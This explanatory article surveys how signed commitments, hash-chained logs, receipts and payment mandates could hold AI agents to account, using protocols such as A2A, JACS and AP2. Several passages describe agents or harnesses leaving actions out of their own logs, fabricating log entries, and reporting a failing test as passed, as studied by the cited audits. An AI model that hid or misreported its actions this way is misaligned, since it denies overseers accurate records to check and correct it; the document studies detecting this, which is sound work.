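# Machine-readable commitments and success conditions as a basis for holding AI agents to account

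## How agents record agreements today, and what holding one to account requires

An AI agent is a software system that acts through tools or messages on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Today, it usually runs on a large language model. Agents that belong to different companies now hand work to one another, and some keep signed records of what they agreed. A machine-readable commitment is a record of this kind that sets down what one party has promised another in a form software can process. A success condition is the statement that must be true for the promise to count as kept. With both, a company could in principle settle whether another company's agent did what it promised, without a new argument over what the words meant.

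Whether that works in practice depends a good deal on what the record contains. Two published formats illustrate how agents record agreements today. A2A is a protocol by which one agent delegates a task to another, and JACS is a format for signed documents between agents.

### Schemas, syntax and semantics

Agents communicate by sending each other messages, which contain text or structured data. To process each other's records, two independently built programs need a shared schema, a published definition of the fields a record has and the type of value each may hold. For example, a schema might require every record to have a "deadline" field that holds a date and time, which software can check instantly.

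The software there checks syntax, which is the form of the record. Semantics is the rule that fixes what a field or message means, and so which states of the world make it true. A record can pass the syntax check even when no rule fixes what its fields mean.

In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built a small group of agents that turned a plain-language description into a software model in Emfatic, a formal language. One agent wrote the software model, and another ran it through a parser, a program that tests text against a grammar. If the text passed, a language model compared it with the original description, since a software model can parse perfectly and still leave out something the user asked for. The parser gives the same result to everyone who runs it on the same text, but the comparison is not guaranteed to, because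 it depends on a language model's interpretation of the two texts.

KQML and FIPA-ACL, two early standards for agent languages, defined a message by its intended effect on an agent's beliefs. To "tell" another agent something was to try to make that agent believe it. Predoaia and colleagues recount that critics objected because nobody can see those beliefs in a system of independently built agents. Many later designs therefore define a message's meaning through things both sides can observe, such as the commitments it creates.

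### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

Three tools from cryptography and record-keeping are common in this field. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file of any length. Changing "March 15" to "March 16" in the file produces a completely different string, so comparing hashes reveals the alteration. A digital signature combines a record's hash with the signer's secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that record. An append-only log lets writers add entries but not change or remove them. A common way to enforce this is to include each entry's hash in the next entry, so that a later edit creates a detectable mismatch. These tools establish who signed a record and whether it has changed since, but not whether the signed statement is true.

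### Who decides that an A2A task is complete

Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses other open standards for agents (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). More than 150 organisations supported the protocol by April 2026 (Linux Foundation, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026).

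In A2A the agent that asks for work is the client and the agent that does the work is the server. The client never sees the server's tools, memory or plans. It sends a message, and for anything longer than a quick answer the server opens a task and returns an identifier and a state. There are nine states:

- "Submitted" and "working" cover a task in progress.
- "Input required" and "authentication required" mean that the task has paused until the client supplies something.
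- "Completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected" are terminal: once a task reaches one of them, it cannot restart.
- "Unspecified" covers an unknown state.

"Rejected" means that the server declined to do the task, not that the client turned down the result.

In the A2A protocol, the server sets a task's state. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data objects, defines a status update as an event "sent by the agent to notify the client". The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists eleven core operations, including sending messages, reading tasks and managing notifications, but none lets a client accept or refuse finished work. A client can request cancellation, but the server may fail to cancel the task. In a sample program that Ghumare reproduces, the server's code runs the agent, attaches the output and immediately reports the task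 as completed, with the text "Done!". The sample is simple, and a careful developer would add a check before reporting completion, but the protocol does not require one.

A2A's task object also has no dedicated field for a success condition. It has six fields: an identifier, a context identifier that groups related exchanges, a status, the outputs (which A2A calls artifacts), a history of messages, and free-form metadata. A2A defines "completed" only as meaning that the task "has finished successfully". A client can write its conditions into the opening message, but the server decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and messages from before the task existed may be missing. The A2A Project warns clients not to rely on finding them there unless the two sides have arranged it separately. The task's record can therefore omit the conditions the client set.

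*Life of a Task*, a guide to the A2A protocol from the A2A Project, states that the client "determines what constitutes an acceptable result". A2A has no field for that judgement, so the client has to keep it in its own files. If the client finds a report inadequate, it opens a new task that refers to the old one, and the old one stays "completed".

Signatures cover only a small part of this. An agent can sign its Agent Card, the file in which it publishes its identity and skills, but the standard objects for tasks, messages and artifacts have no signature field. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into a related gap when they put A2A to work. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they report that the protocol did not carry enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. (They would choose A2A again.)

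A2A is meant to let agents coordinate without exposing their internals, and it allows additions. Two companies could put a success condition in the metadata, or publish an extension and require support for it, but they would have to define the semantics themselves.

### A promise to deliver a report

JACS comes closer to recording a promise. JACS's *Commitment Schema* defines a type of document for agreements between agents, which two or more of them can co-sign, and its documentation includes this example:

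| Field | Value in the example | What the schema allows |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Deliver Q1 analytics report by March 15 | Any text (required) |
| Status | active | One of seven fixed values (required) |
| Terms: deliverable | PDF report with charts | An entry in an open-ended object |
| Terms: deadline | 2026-03-15T00:00:00Z | An entry in the same object |
| Start date | 2026-01-15T00:00:00Z | A date and time |
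| End date | 2026-03-15T00:00:00Z | A date and time |

The printed example has no named parties or signature, so suppose that a supplier's agent made the promise to a customer's agent and both signed it.

The deadline in the structured fields is midnight at the start of 15 March in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC, which the "Z" stands for). If the report arrives at noon UTC that day, it is twelve hours late according to the field but on time according to the sentence, since "by March 15" ordinarily includes the 15th. For a customer in New York, the field's deadline falls at 8 p.m. on 14 March, the day before the date in the sentence. Both agents signed both versions, and the schema has no rule for whether the description or the terms take precedence. The deadline also appears in two separate fields, which match here, but the schema has no rule for a record in which they differ.

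"Q1" causes a different problem. The first calendar quarter of 2026 ends on 31 March, more than two weeks after the deadline, so nobody can deliver a report on the whole quarter in time. "Q1" must therefore mean something else, which the record doesn't specify. It might mean the first fiscal quarter, which ended on 31 December for a company whose financial year begins on 1 October. It might also mean the quarter to date, or the first quarter of the previous year. A supplier that assumed the fiscal quarter could send an accurate report on time that is useless to a customer who expected figures from January onwards. When two parties use the same field or word with different meanings, this is called semantic divergence, and no check of the record's syntax would catch it.

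The schema accepts this record as valid, although someone probably wrote it just to show where the fields go, and two careful companies would write a better one. The schema would accept far less, since it requires only a description and a status. One line of sample code in the documentation creates a commitment from the words "Deliver report".

Much of the rest is also free text. JACS has a field for a question that verifies completion and another for the answer, and both are plain strings. For the report, they might hold "Has the report arrived?" and "Yes". Software can confirm that each field contains text, but nothing in the schema lets it determine whether "Yes" is correct, who was supposed to answer, or on what evidence. Similarly, the status "completed" means that the commitment was "successfully fulfilled", but the schema does not specify which party may set it.

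JACS does go further than A2A on one point, because it lets a party mark a commitment as disputed and give a reason, though again in free text. Each change of status produces a new version linked to the previous one, so the customer's objection would at least be recorded.

### What accountability consists of

Accountability has no settled definition. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone that found 113 different conceptions of it. Cranefield and Oren nevertheless find the same few parts across the fields they survey, from public policy to computer science. An accountor gives the account, and an accountee may ask for it. The relationship covers a limited domain of tasks or decisions, within which the accountor has obligations. There is also a process for examining the account, and the accountee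 has some power to impose sanctions, demand changes or provide redress afterwards.

The process usually has three phases, which Cranefield and Oren take from the public administration literature. First, the accountor reports what it did. In the debate that follows, the accountee asks questions and the accountor explains or defends itself. Finally, the accountee reaches a judgement and decides how to respond. It may punish the accountor, or it may instead want the error put right, money for the harm, or changes that stop the same thing from happening again.

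Everything in the last phase depends on the standard. Cranefield and Oren describe two ancestors of modern accountability, the audit and the assembly of ancient Athens. An audit checks whether a steward's accounts are in order, by rules that are clear beforehand. In the assembly, officials had to justify their conduct to the citizens, and in this kind of political accountability people may disagree about the criteria themselves. A delivery deadline ought to work like an audit. In Cranefield and Oren's example, a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport. Both driver and passenger know the limit, so they can tell whether a complaint is justified. A passenger who arrives after 25 minutes has no complaint, even if 20 was possible. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late, the passenger does have one, though pursuing it may not be worth the trouble.

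In the example, the report arrives at noon on 15 March. In the information phase, the supplier's agent produces the signed commitment, the PDF and the time of delivery, and the customer's agent contests none of it. The two sides then debate which of two deadlines applies and which months "Q1" covers, and the signed record supports either side. To reach a judgement, the customer must choose a standard, and the supplier can reasonably say it never agreed to that standard. Even if the customer won the argument, the record would contain no agreed consequence. The terms could have included compensation for late delivery. Since a software agent has no money of its own, the company behind it would have to pay.

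Cranefield and Oren suggest that when agents belong to different organisations and have no common protocol in advance, some form of ontology "would potentially be required". An ontology here is a formal vocabulary for concepts such as obligations and sanctions.

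## What signatures, logs and receipts prove

If the customer in the quarterly-report example claims that the report never arrived, the supplier's agent might answer with a signed log, a receipt from the customer's own server, or a mathematical proof that the delivery met the agreed condition. Each proves something different, and the signed log, the easiest to produce, proves the least.

### Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints

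A valid signature on the log entry "report sent, 14 March, 21:00" shows that someone with the supplier's secret key signed those words. The signer could be the agent, an employee or a thief. The time is only the signer's claim, because the signer could have written any time in the entry.

An append-only log usually relies on a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

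h(k) = H( h(k−1) ‖ entry k )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If the supplier edits entry 40 in a log of 100, every hash from the 40th onwards changes. But the supplier runs the log, so it can recompute them. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a log for robots, states that an attacker who can replace the full log and every outside checkpoint can calculate a new, consistent chain.

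A checkpoint is a copy of the log's latest hash that somebody else keeps. If the customer received the hash of entry 100 on the evening of 14 March, the supplier cannot later change any of the first 100 entries without creating a mismatch with the customer's copy. The checkpoint also shows that those entries existed by that evening.

Many newer logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, level by level, until one root hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the log's keeper supplies about one hash per level. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built such a log for agents that run on a person's own computer. For a log of 10,000 entries, each of these proofs took 448 bytes (14 hashes). A consistency proof shows that a log begins with the whole of an earlier version. In Zhang's design, every agent action that needs permission passes through the program that keeps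 the log, so the log is complete as long as that program is trustworthy. Someone with full control of the computer could still stop the program and rebuild the tree.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the writer made them. It is complete if it records every event of the relevant kind. Signatures and hash chains protect only integrity.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment beforehand, and a separate authorization server records the approvals. Every external email must pass through a mail gateway, which keeps its own log. The agent's signed log lists three emails, and every hash and signature in it verifies, but the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the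 fourth outside its normal logging, the agent's log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

Zhao then proves a general result about checking the claim that every action in some period followed a stated policy. The possible verdicts are "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable". The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and that independent parties accurately record what passes through them.

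If an agent sends two approved emails in a month and logs both, its log is identical to the one it would have if it had also sent a third email without approval and left it out. The signatures verify either way, and so does any checkpoint of the logged entries. An auditor who reads only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Stronger cryptography on the same entries would not help, because the omitted email is not among them.

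Proving a violation takes much less evidence than proving compliance. If the list of approvals is complete, one authentic email without an approval disproves the claim that every email was approved, even if other emails are missing from the records. Signed entries can help prove a violation, but they cannot prove on their own that none occurred.

The supplier, by contrast, promised that one thing would happen, so one authentic record of delivery is enough to show that it did. Supporting the customer's claim that nothing was delivered would take a complete record of everything that reached the customer, and normally the customer keeps that record. If the supplier had instead promised never to pass the customer's data to anyone else, it would be in the same position as the email firm, because a clean log could not prove that it had kept its promise.

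### Twenty-eight false records

Zhao's proof covers omissions, but a party that writes its own log can also invent entries. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests both in harnesses, the software that runs a language model as an agent, calls its tools and records what happens. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming harness, and then made aider falsify that log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nothing had changed after aider wrote the records. A second log, which the test environment kept outside the harness, exposed all 28 falsifications.

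The outside log recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program compared this log with the harness's own record. An entry found only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's record, and an entry found only in the harness's record had been fabricated or altered.

Those 28 records were an easy test, because the researchers knew what was false in them. For a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules in advance and ran three harnesses with a model from a different company. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered records. It also found faults that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of its 28 runs.

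Careful reading was a poor substitute for the outside log. Given one record at a time, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of genuine ones.

An outside log can still record a false result if it is in the wrong place. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues had the harness tell the model that a failing software test had passed. The false result entered both the harness's record and the log of messages. The log of processes showed the real result in all 11 runs where a test failed, because it held the test's exit code.

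Whoever runs the outside log could rewrite it too, so the researchers checked 708 logged calls against the model provider's own copies, and all of them matched. If the supplier in the report example kept both logs, the customer would need a similar copy from someone else. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

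### Receipts from the receiving side

The service that receives an agent's request is an obvious candidate to keep the second record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that this service should sign a receipt for what it observed, instead of leaving the job to the agent or the company that runs it. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent carries an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The issuer of the token signs it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
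2. When the agent calls a service, the service checks the token and writes a receipt. The receipt identifies the agent and the type of action, and it includes hashes of the input and output, the time, and a result of "success", "error" or "denied".
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key and publishes it in a public append-only log.
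4. The owner finds the receipts through a reference derived from the token, then verifies and decrypts them.

If the supplier's agent had uploaded the report to a customer server that used Sello, the supplier would hold the customer's signature on the arrival time and a hash of what arrived. The customer would find it hard to deny receiving it. However, "success" would mean only that the upload worked, and none of Sello's standard fields records whether the PDF covers the right quarter.

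Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipts when it avoids participating services, that a service colluding with the agent's operator can sign a false one, and that services have little reason to issue receipts today. In a dispute between two companies, the receiving service may also belong to the other side, and a customer that hoped to avoid paying could withhold the receipt.

### Which claims a record can settle

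An honest receipt may still lack the information a dispute turns on. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give a precise test for this. Let τ stand for everything that happened in a run, E(τ) for the evidence kept from it, and c(τ) for the truth about some claim. The evidence is sufficient for the claim if, for any two possible runs,

E(τ₁) = E(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

Evidence can settle a claim only if, whenever two runs leave the same evidence, the claim is true in both or false in both. A receipt that records only a delivery time can't settle the claim "the supplier sent the right report", because a report on the wrong quarter would have left the same receipt.

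Zhu and Chang applied the test to a simulated hotel market in which software agents sell rooms to simulated buyers. They chose 12 claims. Eight concern a single transaction, such as the seller's profit or the buyer's gain, and four concern the whole experiment, such as whether two groups of transactions differed only in the rule under study.

| Evidence kept | Claims it settles (of 12) |
|---|---|
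| Outcome figures | 0 |
| Transcript and outcome | 0 |
| Generic signed receipt | 0 |
| ClaimReceipt's transaction receipt, opened to an auditor | 6 |
| Full ClaimReceipt record | 12 |

The generic signed receipt cannot settle any of the claims because it omits the facts they depend on. The buyer's gain, for example, depends on how much the buyer privately valued the room. The full record's score of 12 out of 12 is less impressive than it looks, since Zhu and Chang designed that record around these claims.

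ClaimReceipt also deals with missing records. Before an experiment starts, its operator signs a manifest that lists every planned transaction and the rules for analysing the results. A program then returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive" for each claim. In a live test of 30 transactions, the complete set passed the check for missing records. When the researchers withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the program returned "inconclusive" because the manifest listed 30. When they withheld the private data instead, the check for missing records still passed, but the claims about profit and gain became inconclusive. The receipts added 0.021% to the time the model took and 9.9 kilobytes of storage per transaction.

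The program also reproduced all five verdicts from an earlier manual audit of 1,392 records. One of those verdicts was that an experiment was invalid because its two groups used different offer formats. The program gave the expected answer on 11 planted faults and raised no false alarms on eight harmless variations. These were small tests in a single simulated market, and one operator held all the keys. A manifest also cannot reveal a transaction that the operator kept out of the system from the start.

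For a single promise, the signed commitment can partly replace the manifest. Both companies agreed that a report was due, so a missing report is easier to notice than a missing email. They would still have to agree on what evidence to keep.

Agreeing on the text of a specification may not be enough either. Zhu and Chang gave their specification to a language model and asked it to predict the program's verdict on the 11 faults. Its predictions were correct for three. They treat this result as exploratory because they tested only one model and had changed the procedure after a first attempt failed, but they conclude that their specification is still ambiguous to an independent reader.

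### Proofs that an action met a condition

A different approach is to attach a proof to the action itself. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, outlines how an agent could show that what it is about to do satisfies an agreed condition. The parties first write the condition as a predicate, a formal statement that is true or false depending on the values put into it. Software then translates the predicate into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false:

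- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², which is zero only if they are equal.
- "P and Q" becomes P + Q, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "P or Q" becomes P × Q, which is zero if either is zero.
- A comparison such as "a is less than b" becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it does not.

A cryptographic proof system can then produce a short certificate that the whole expression equals zero. Anyone can check the certificate without repeating the calculation, and some proof systems keep the underlying data private.

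Take the condition that the report arrived before the deadline and is the same file the supplier signed. Let t be the arrival time, D the deadline, f the hash of the file that arrived and g the hash of the signed file. The condition becomes

[t < D] + (f − g)²

where the bracket is 0 if the report was on time and 1 if it was late. Suppose the right file arrived at noon UTC on 15 March. If D is the start of that day, as in the record's structured field, the total is 1 and no valid certificate should exist. If D is the end of the day, as in the record's sentence, the total is 0 and the supplier can produce one. Gabbay notes that a certificate does not prove that the formal specification is the right one. It also depends on its inputs, so a false arrival time would yield a valid certificate for a late report.

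### PeerReview: replay against a reference program

Two older systems, neither designed for AI agents, produce a verdict from cryptographic evidence. One is PeerReview, which Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built for networks that span several organisations. It detects computers that break the network's rules.

In PeerReview, each computer, or node, keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. It attaches a signed statement of its latest hash to every message, and the recipient returns a similar statement with its acknowledgement. Each side then has proof that the other logged the message, so neither can remove it later without detection. This makes the logs complete in a way that a log with a single writer is not, but only for messages to or from an honest node. A dishonest node might still keep different logs for different partners, so nodes forward the signed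 statements to witnesses, which are other nodes that check whether all the statements fit a single log.

The witnesses also check the node's behaviour by running a reference implementation, a copy of the program the node is supposed to run, on the inputs from the log. PeerReview requires this program to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Any difference between the replayed outputs and the logged ones therefore proves a fault. For example, if a node with 10 units of storage to allocate has already granted 8 and then grants 5 more, it has sent a message that the reference program would never send. A witness can pass the signed evidence to any other node, which can repeat the replay and reach the same result.

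A node that fails to answer is harder to judge, because a slow network looks the same as a refusal. PeerReview marks such a node as "suspected" rather than "exposed", and the node can clear itself by responding. A similar rule would suit the customer that withholds a receipt.

In PeerReview, every party accepts a reference implementation as the definition of correct behaviour. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves some misbehaviour undetected. If a storage network lets its members declare how much space they will contribute, and zero is a valid answer, replaying the logs cannot expose a member who contributes nothing, because that member violates the spirit of the rules but not the letter. Replay also cannot easily catch a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, since the false reading enters the log as an ordinary input.

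The method is harder to apply to language models. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes an auditing system for groups of agents, points out that a language model has no reference implementation, that its output is not deterministic, and that agents built on it act on the physical world. The missing reference implementation seems a more serious obstacle than the nondeterminism. Suppose an operator logged the model version and the random choices, and a rerun reproduced the quarterly report word for word. That would show that this model wrote the report, but not that the report was right, because there is no program whose output both companies accepted in advance as correct.

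Replay can still check the ordinary software around a model. ClaimReceipt reran 600 transactions with scripted sellers from start to finish. For the 792 records from its language-model experiments, it started from the recorded offer and replayed only the later steps, such as the buyer's choice and the profit calculation. All of them matched.

### FairSwap: payment against a fixed description

FairSwap, which Stefan Dziembowski, Lisa Eckey and Sebastian Faust published in 2018, checks the product rather than the process. It lets strangers buy and sell a digital file through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules.

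In the protocol, as summarised in *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022), the buyer and seller first agree on a smart contract. The seller commits to the secret key for an encrypted copy of the file without yet revealing the key. The buyer checks the seller's messages and pays a fixed sum into the contract. The seller then reveals the key to the contract, and the buyer can open the file. If the file is wrong, the buyer submits a proof of misbehaviour, and the contract checks it and pays out according to the result. *OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) made this kind of exchange cheaper when nothing goes wrong, with the contract acting as arbiter only if the two sides disagree.

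FairSwap guarantees that the buyer gets the goods if and only if the seller gets the money. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) notes that this guarantee does not meaningfully extend to physical goods, because FairSwap works only for goods that can be represented as numbers.

The shared standard in these exchanges is a description of the file that the buyer and seller agree on before the sale. Ersoy, Genç and colleagues write in *Practical Exchange for Unique Digital Goods* that this description is usually the file's hash. A hash works well for an existing film or piece of software whose correct hash is public. It works less well for a unique file, because the buyer has to take the seller's word that the hash belongs to the right file.

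A language model's output does not have to be repeatable for this to work, since the contract checks only the delivered file. But the quarterly report does not exist when the two companies make their agreement, so they have no hash to agree on. They would need a predicate that a program can evaluate on any file the supplier might send. A program could probably check that the file is a PDF with at least one chart, but it could not check that the analysis is sound. The predicate would also have to specify which months "Q1" covers, because the contract would pay out based on whichever definition its code contained.

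## Signed records of what a person wants an agent to do

Before a customer's agent can order a quarterly report, someone at the customer has to tell it what to buy and how much it may spend. Signed intent is a record of such an instruction and its limits that the principal signs before the agent acts. In payment protocols, this record is called a mandate.

Suppose a manager signs a mandate for "a Q1 analytics report, at most $5,000". The mandate permits the company's agent to buy the report, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell, and the agent may return without one. The supplier's promise to deliver the report by 15 March is a commitment, because it binds one company to another. An agent that agrees to pay $6,000 has exceeded its mandate, even if the supplier then delivers what it promised. If the agent pays $4,000 and the report never arrives, the supplier has broken its commitment, but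 the agent has kept to its mandate.

The signature on a mandate also covers only its words, not the wish behind them. "Q1" is as ambiguous here as it was in the supplier's promise, so a report could match the mandate's wording and still cover months the manager has no use for.

### A purchase in AP2 while the buyer is away

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes the launch version as having an intent mandate to record the request, a cart mandate to approve the final basket, and a separate payment mandate.

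The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either type can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one particular purchase. Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, and work on it continues there.

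A buyer who is present approves the closed mandates directly. Open mandates are for a buyer who wants the agent to act later and alone. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps of such a purchase:

1. The shopping agent works out what the buyer wants and drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A "trusted surface" displays both drafts. This is a screen that runs on ordinary, predictable software, with no language model involved. The buyer confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and consents. The trusted surface then signs both mandates with the buyer's key, and the buyer can leave.
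3. The agent fills a cart at a shop. The merchant returns a signed checkout, which lists the goods and the price.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this cart and signs both with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card or other means of payment. If the payment meets the buyer's conditions, the credential provider returns a payment token.
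6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks the goods against the buyer's conditions and starts the payment. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout.
7. The processor signs a payment receipt and the merchant signs a checkout receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of the closed mandate it answers.

The samples in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* follow the purchase of a pair of gold trainers for $199:

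| Record | Contents in the sample | Signer | Link to other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | One acceptable item, one permitted merchant | Buyer, or the agent's provider | Contains the agent's public key |
| Open payment mandate | At most 20,000 cents, to the same merchant | Buyer, or the agent's provider | Contains the agent's public key and the hash of the open checkout mandate |
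| Merchant's checkout | The trainers, the price, shipping and return terms | Merchant | None |
| Closed checkout mandate | The merchant's checkout | Agent | Contains the hashes of the open checkout mandate and the merchant's checkout |
| Closed payment mandate | 19,900 cents, the merchant, the card | Agent | Contains the hashes of the open payment mandate and the merchant's checkout |

The agent's public key in the open mandates prevents another agent from using them. The hashes link the rest, so attaching the buyer's approval to a different cart would create a mismatch. Both open mandates in the sample expire after one hour. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, which could be weeks if the instruction is to wait for a price to fall.

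Of the records in this chain, the merchant's checkout comes closest to a commitment. According to AP2, a merchant signs the cart to signal that it will fulfil the order. The buyer's mandates contain no promise to the merchant until the agent closes them.

The "buyer's signature" may not come from the buyer. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer gives the buyer a digital credential, and the buyer's trusted surface signs with the credential's key. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the buyer the mandate and then signs with its own key. The sample's signing key is labelled "agent-provider-key-1", so the sample uses the second arrangement. A merchant can check that the provider signed, but must trust the provider's claim that the buyer agreed. That could matter in a dispute over whether the provider's agent misunderstood the buyer,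 because the provider would also have produced the main evidence of what the buyer approved. AP2 does require the provider to keep the key inaccessible to the agent.

### What the chain of mandates guarantees

If the agent in the sample mistakenly tries to pay $250, the credential provider's software compares 25,000 cents with the limit of 20,000 and must refuse. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires deterministic code to make these checks, even at a company that uses a language model to handle the rest of the sale. This is a stronger safeguard than a log because the check happens before any money moves.

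The safeguard protects only against actions that violate the constraints. If a misleading product page leads the agent to choose the worse of two permitted items, every signature and hash will still verify, and the purchase will still be within the mandate.

The checks are also divided between companies. To protect the buyer's privacy, the credential provider receives the payment mandates but not the checkout mandates, so it can check that the amount is within the limit but not that the trainers are the right ones. The merchant checks the trainers, although it profits from the sale. In a later dispute, someone else can repeat the merchant's check on the same records, so a merchant that approved the wrong item would leave evidence of it.

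Limits that span several purchases are harder to enforce. An agent could use one open mandate to approve several carts, so AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule depends on the agent obeying it, although AP2 is otherwise designed to avoid trusting the agent. AP2 also has a budget constraint for repeated payments, but somebody has to keep the running total.

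The chain of signed records does not cover delivery. A checkout receipt has a status of "Success" or "Error" and, if the checkout succeeded, an order number. It has no field for whether the trainers arrived. If the customer's agent bought the quarterly report through AP2, the receipts would show that the purchase went through even if the customer were still waiting for the PDF.

To verify the records in a dispute, AP2 requires that each hash match and that each constraint hold when re-evaluated. The mandates can then serve as evidence of what the buyer and the other parties saw. AP2 leaves others to resolve the dispute. In Cranefield and Oren's terms, the mandates supply much of the account and part of the standard, but not the judgement or the consequences.

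### Which conditions have typed fields

Version 0.2 of AP2 defines two typed constraints (ones whose values software can test) for checkout mandates: permitted merchants and acceptable items. It defines eight for payment mandates:

- an amount range for a single payment
- a total budget
- how often the agent may pay
- permitted payees
- permitted cards or accounts
- permitted payment initiation services, which start bank payments for a customer
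- a range of payment dates
- a link to a particular open checkout mandate

Each constraint comes with a rule for evaluating it, unlike the free-text terms in JACS. In one example from AP2, the buyer wants one pair of shoes, in either red or blue, and one pair of socks. The rule accepts a cart with red shoes and socks, but rejects a cart with both pairs of shoes or with only the red shoes.

Even a typed field can be ambiguous. The amount range in AP2 takes whole numbers of cents, yet the example beside it gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget constraint doesn't specify a unit, and its example is 1000.00. Payment amounts are in cents, so a program that compared the two numbers directly would refuse a $199 purchase (19,900) even if the buyer meant the budget to be $1,000. These are probably documentation errors in a young protocol and easy to correct. But two companies that implemented the current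 text could disagree about whether the same signed mandate allows a purchase.

Many ordinary instructions fit these fields only in part. If a buyer asks for a pair of shoes "under 250 dollars, size 43", a maximum of 24,999 cents captures "under 250". But the limit applies to the whole payment, so a $245 pair with $10 shipping would fail. If the buyer meant the price of the shoes alone, the agent would have to set a higher limit.

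There is no field for the size, so the agent has to find the shop's identifiers for suitable shoes in size 43 and list them as acceptable items. In the sample, the size appears only at the end of the identifier, "supershoe_limited_edition_gold_sneaker_womens_9_0". The title in the open mandate is just "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". A trusted surface that displayed only titles could obtain a valid signature from a buyer who never saw the size. The merchant's software would compare identifiers, so if the agent had chosen the wrong one, the wrong size would pass.

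"The cheapest direct flight" is harder to express, because AP2's standard constraints have no field for the number of stops or for "cheapest". The agent could search first and list one flight as the only acceptable item, but the mandate would then authorise that flight whether or not it was the cheapest. A price limit wouldn't guarantee the cheapest flight either, since a flight under the limit can still cost more than another direct flight.

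Companies can add constraints to AP2, but they must publish a name, a schema and an evaluation algorithm for each one. Airlines and travel sites could define a maximum number of stops, for example. They would need to agree on what "direct" means, because airlines use it for a flight that keeps the same flight number but may stop on the way, while many travellers use it to mean nonstop. A constraint for "cheapest" would have to specify which sellers to compare, when to compare them and how to treat baggage fees. The merchant evaluates checkout constraints, so it would also need evidence of its competitors' prices.

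A merchant that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. It can return an error called "unresolved_constraint", which brings the buyer back to approve the final purchase in person. This is a sensible default, but it makes a new constraint useful only with merchants that have adopted it.

There is no obvious algorithm for deciding what counts as "a really nice hotel", but the agent can turn the request into a shortlist of three hotels for the buyer to approve. Similarly, when the buyer will be away, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of what to buy and the buyer to confirm it. This could work well if the buyer reads the list, but the signature is the same if they tap "approve" without reading it.

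One of AP2's sample instructions has the same difficulty. It asks an agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The price limit and quantity fit typed fields, but "close to the main stage" doesn't, and the agent may not be able to list acceptable seats by identifier if the organiser hasn't published them yet.

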